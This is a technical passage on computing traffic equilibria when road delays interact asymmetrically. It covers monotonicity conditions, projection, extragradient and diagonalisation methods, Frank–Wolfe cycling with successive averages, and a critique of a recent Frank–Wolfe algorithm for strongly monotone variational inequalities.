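The demand is fixed, so the differences add up to zero. Squaring their sum gives that the bracket equals −(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)/2. The left side is therefore (1 − c/2) times the sum of squares, so the delays are strongly monotone with μ = 1 − c/2 as long as c is below 2.

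Only the average of the two cross-effects between each pair of roads enters this calculation, so delays can be both strongly monotone and very asymmetric. Two roads whose delays rise by a and b per unit of their own traffic, and by p and q per unit of each other's, meet the condition if 4ab > (p + q)². In 1983 Heydecker proposed a simpler test, *diagonal dominance*, which compares each road's own effect directly with its cross-effects. The three roads pass it only if c is below 1.

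### Which guarantees survive

An equilibrium exists whenever the delays are continuous, even if they are not monotone. The map that sends each feasible flow f to the feasible flow nearest to f − l(f) is continuous, so it has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. Hammond (1984), in *Solving Asymmetric Variational Inequality Problems and Systems of Equations*, shows that the fixed points are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality.

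The flow bound of Lemma 3.5 also survives, because its proof never used the potential. If g is a feasible flow with equilibrium gap G, the same steps as before give Σ (g_e − f̂_e)(l_e(g) − l_e(f̂)) ≤ G, and strong monotonicity then gives

Σ (g_e − f̂_e)² ≤ G/μ.

Setting G = 0 proves that the equilibrium is unique. For the three roads, the squared flow error is at most G/(1 − c/2).

The original proof bounded each road's term in the sum separately, which no longer works because a term can be negative. With c = 1 and traffic of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the three roads, the delays are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 hours. Road 3 has less traffic than at equilibrium but a longer delay, because road 1 has more traffic, so road 3's term is negative. The equilibrium gap is 0.07, which bounds the squared error by 0.14, but the squared error is actually 0.0067. The bound is loose for the same reason as with two linear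 roads.

The other way to reach these guarantees, finding a flow that nearly minimises Φ, is not available without a potential. A solver can still compute the equilibrium gap of any flow, and Correa and Stier-Moses note that tests of convergence have to rely on measures of this kind. *The existence and calculation of traffic equilibria* (Smith, 1983) constructs a different function that measures how far a flow is from equilibrium, and gives an algorithm that steadily reduces this function to zero if the delays are monotone and smooth and a boundary condition holds.

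### Projection methods

The projection method is the projected subgradient method, with step size s, applied to interacting delays. Dafermos's algorithm of 1980 is of this type.

To see why it converges, let u be the error f − f̂ and let Δ be the vector of differences in delay between f and f̂. By the variational inequality, a projection step leaves f̂ where it is. Projection never increases the distance between two points, so after one step the squared error is at most

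|u − sΔ|² = |u|² − 2s·u·Δ + s²|Δ|² ≤ (1 − 2sμ + s²L²)·|u|²,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the delay vector. The factor is below 1 if s is less than 2μ/L², and it is smallest, 1 − μ²/L², at s = μ/L².

For the three roads with c = 1, the vector Δ is as long as u but points 60 degrees away from it, so subtracting the delays moves the flow at an angle to the direct path to the equilibrium. Here μ = 1/2 and L = 1. With s = 1/2, the error shrinks by 13% per step near the equilibrium, so each further correct digit takes 16 steps. With s = 1, the flow circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, whereas without the interaction (c = 0) the same step size would take it exactly to the equilibrium in one step.

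At c = 2 the angle is 90 degrees and every projection step near the equilibrium increases the error. Korpelevich's *extragradient method* (1977) handles this case. It takes a trial step, evaluates the delays there, and uses them to take a step from the original flow. It needs only monotone, Lipschitz delays and a step size below 1/L. At c = 2, with s = 0.4, the error again shrinks by about 13% per step, though each step takes two projections instead of one.

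Projecting the traffic on roads can take a lot of computation in a large network. Projecting the traffic on routes is easier, because it splits into a small problem for each origin-destination pair, but route delays are often not strongly monotone even when road delays are. Bertsekas and Gafni proved that the method still converges in this case.

A popular alternative is *diagonalisation*. It fixes the traffic on all other roads in each delay function, solves the resulting ordinary network by minimising its potential, and repeats with the new traffic. In the three-road example each round multiplies the error by c, so the method converges for c below 1, whereas the projection method works for c up to 2. In practice diagonalisation often performs better than the theory guarantees. Fisk and Nguyen's *Solution Algorithms for Network Equilibrium Models with Asymmetric User Costs* (1982) compared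 several methods on a small network with controlled intersections and found diagonalisation the most efficient. Mahmassani and Mouskos found that it converged on three networks, including the Texas highway network, that did not meet the known conditions for convergence.

All these guarantees depend on monotonicity. Griesbach and colleagues proved that equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute on parallel roads with interacting linear delays that need not satisfy this condition.

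### Why ordinary Frank–Wolfe can run in circles

Frank–Wolfe can run without a potential, because each step can stop where the old flow and the target flow have the same total travel time under the delays at that point.

Hammond uses the three roads with c = 1 to show that this can fail. Suppose everyone is on road 1, which takes 1 hour while road 2 takes no time. When an amount w of traffic has moved to road 2, road 1 takes (1 − w) + w = 1 hour and road 2 takes w hours, so road 2 stays quicker until everyone has moved. By the same calculation, everyone then moves to road 3, and then back to road 1. The equilibrium gap is 1 after every step, although the delays are strongly monotone.

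The cycle disappears if the steps shrink as in the method of successive averages. At c = 1 the quickest road is always the one after the fullest, counting road 1 as the one after road 3. If ties for quickest go to the road chosen at the previous step, the shares after 17 steps are 7/18, 5/18 and 6/18. The three numerators never differ by more than 2, so the error is inversely proportional to the number of steps, and each further digit of accuracy takes ten times as many steps.

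Hammond conjectured in 1984 that these shrinking steps always work when the delays are strongly monotone. *Convergence of the Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) proves it, assuming only that the delays are monotone and smooth and that the steps shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit. Planners have long used successive averages as a heuristic for models without a potential, and the theorem justifies this for monotone delays. The method's rate of convergence is still an open problem for feasible sets with corners, such as the set of feasible flows on a road network.

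### A Frank–Wolfe method with a rate

Rahimi Baghbadorani, Mohajerin Esfahani and Grammatico (2025), in *A Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Strongly Monotone Variational Inequalities*, combine a fast projection method by Nesterov and Scrimali with Frank–Wolfe steps. They measure accuracy by the function

F(x) = the maximum over feasible flows y of Σ l_e(y)(x_e − y_e) + (μ/2)·Σ (x_e − y_e)².

F is strongly convex, never negative, and zero only at the equilibrium. Setting y = f̂ shows that the squared flow error is at most 2F(x)/μ, so flows that nearly minimise F are close to the equilibrium, as was true of the potential. For the three roads with c = 1, F equals the squared distance from the even split when x is close to it. In general F is hard to evaluate because the delays in it change with y, so the method only keeps an upper bound on it.

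The method replaces each of the two projections in an outer step with a game between two players who choose feasible flows. It solves the game by Frank–Wolfe, which needs only quickest-route searches. Let γ = L/μ, which is 2 for the three roads at c = 1. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of γ·log(1/ε) outer steps, compared with γ²·log(1/ε) steps for the simple projection method. Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues put the inner work at order log(1/ε) per outer step and the total at order log²(1/ε), provided the solution of every inner game lies in the interior of the feasible set. With a simpler rule for the inner step size, they give a total of order log(1/ε)/ε.

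The interior condition is restrictive, because a flow that leaves any route empty lies on the boundary. The argument for the log² rate also has a gap. The theorem behind the inner rate requires the interaction between the players to be weak compared with the curvature of each player's objective. In one of the two games, the interaction has strength L − μ/2 and one player's curvature is μ/2. Since L is at least μ, the requirement cannot hold, and the step-size formula gives a negative number. It would be safer to compute each projection with ordinary Frank–Wolfe. Squared distance is convex, so the method converges even if the solution is on the boundary, but the general guarantee is then of order 1/ε searches per projection.

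The traffic experiment uses a ring motorway with five origin-destination pairs, each of which can go clockwise or anticlockwise. With h(x) = 1 + x + x², the delay on a stretch of motorway is 10·h(its traffic) + h(traffic on its exit ramp), while the ramp's delay depends only on the ramp's traffic, so the delays are asymmetric. Rahimi Baghbadorani and colleagues compare their method with simple projection and with Nesterov and Scrimali's method, and report that it performs well. They count projections and linear minimisations, not computing time. Because each pair has two routes, the feasible set is a product of five intervals, and projecting onto it is trivial. The test therefore cannot show whether the method saves work on a large network.

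They acknowledge further limitations. The method has nested loops, needs L and μ in advance, and requires strong monotonicity, which even the merging roads lack because moving a vehicle from one approach to the other doesn't change the wait on either.
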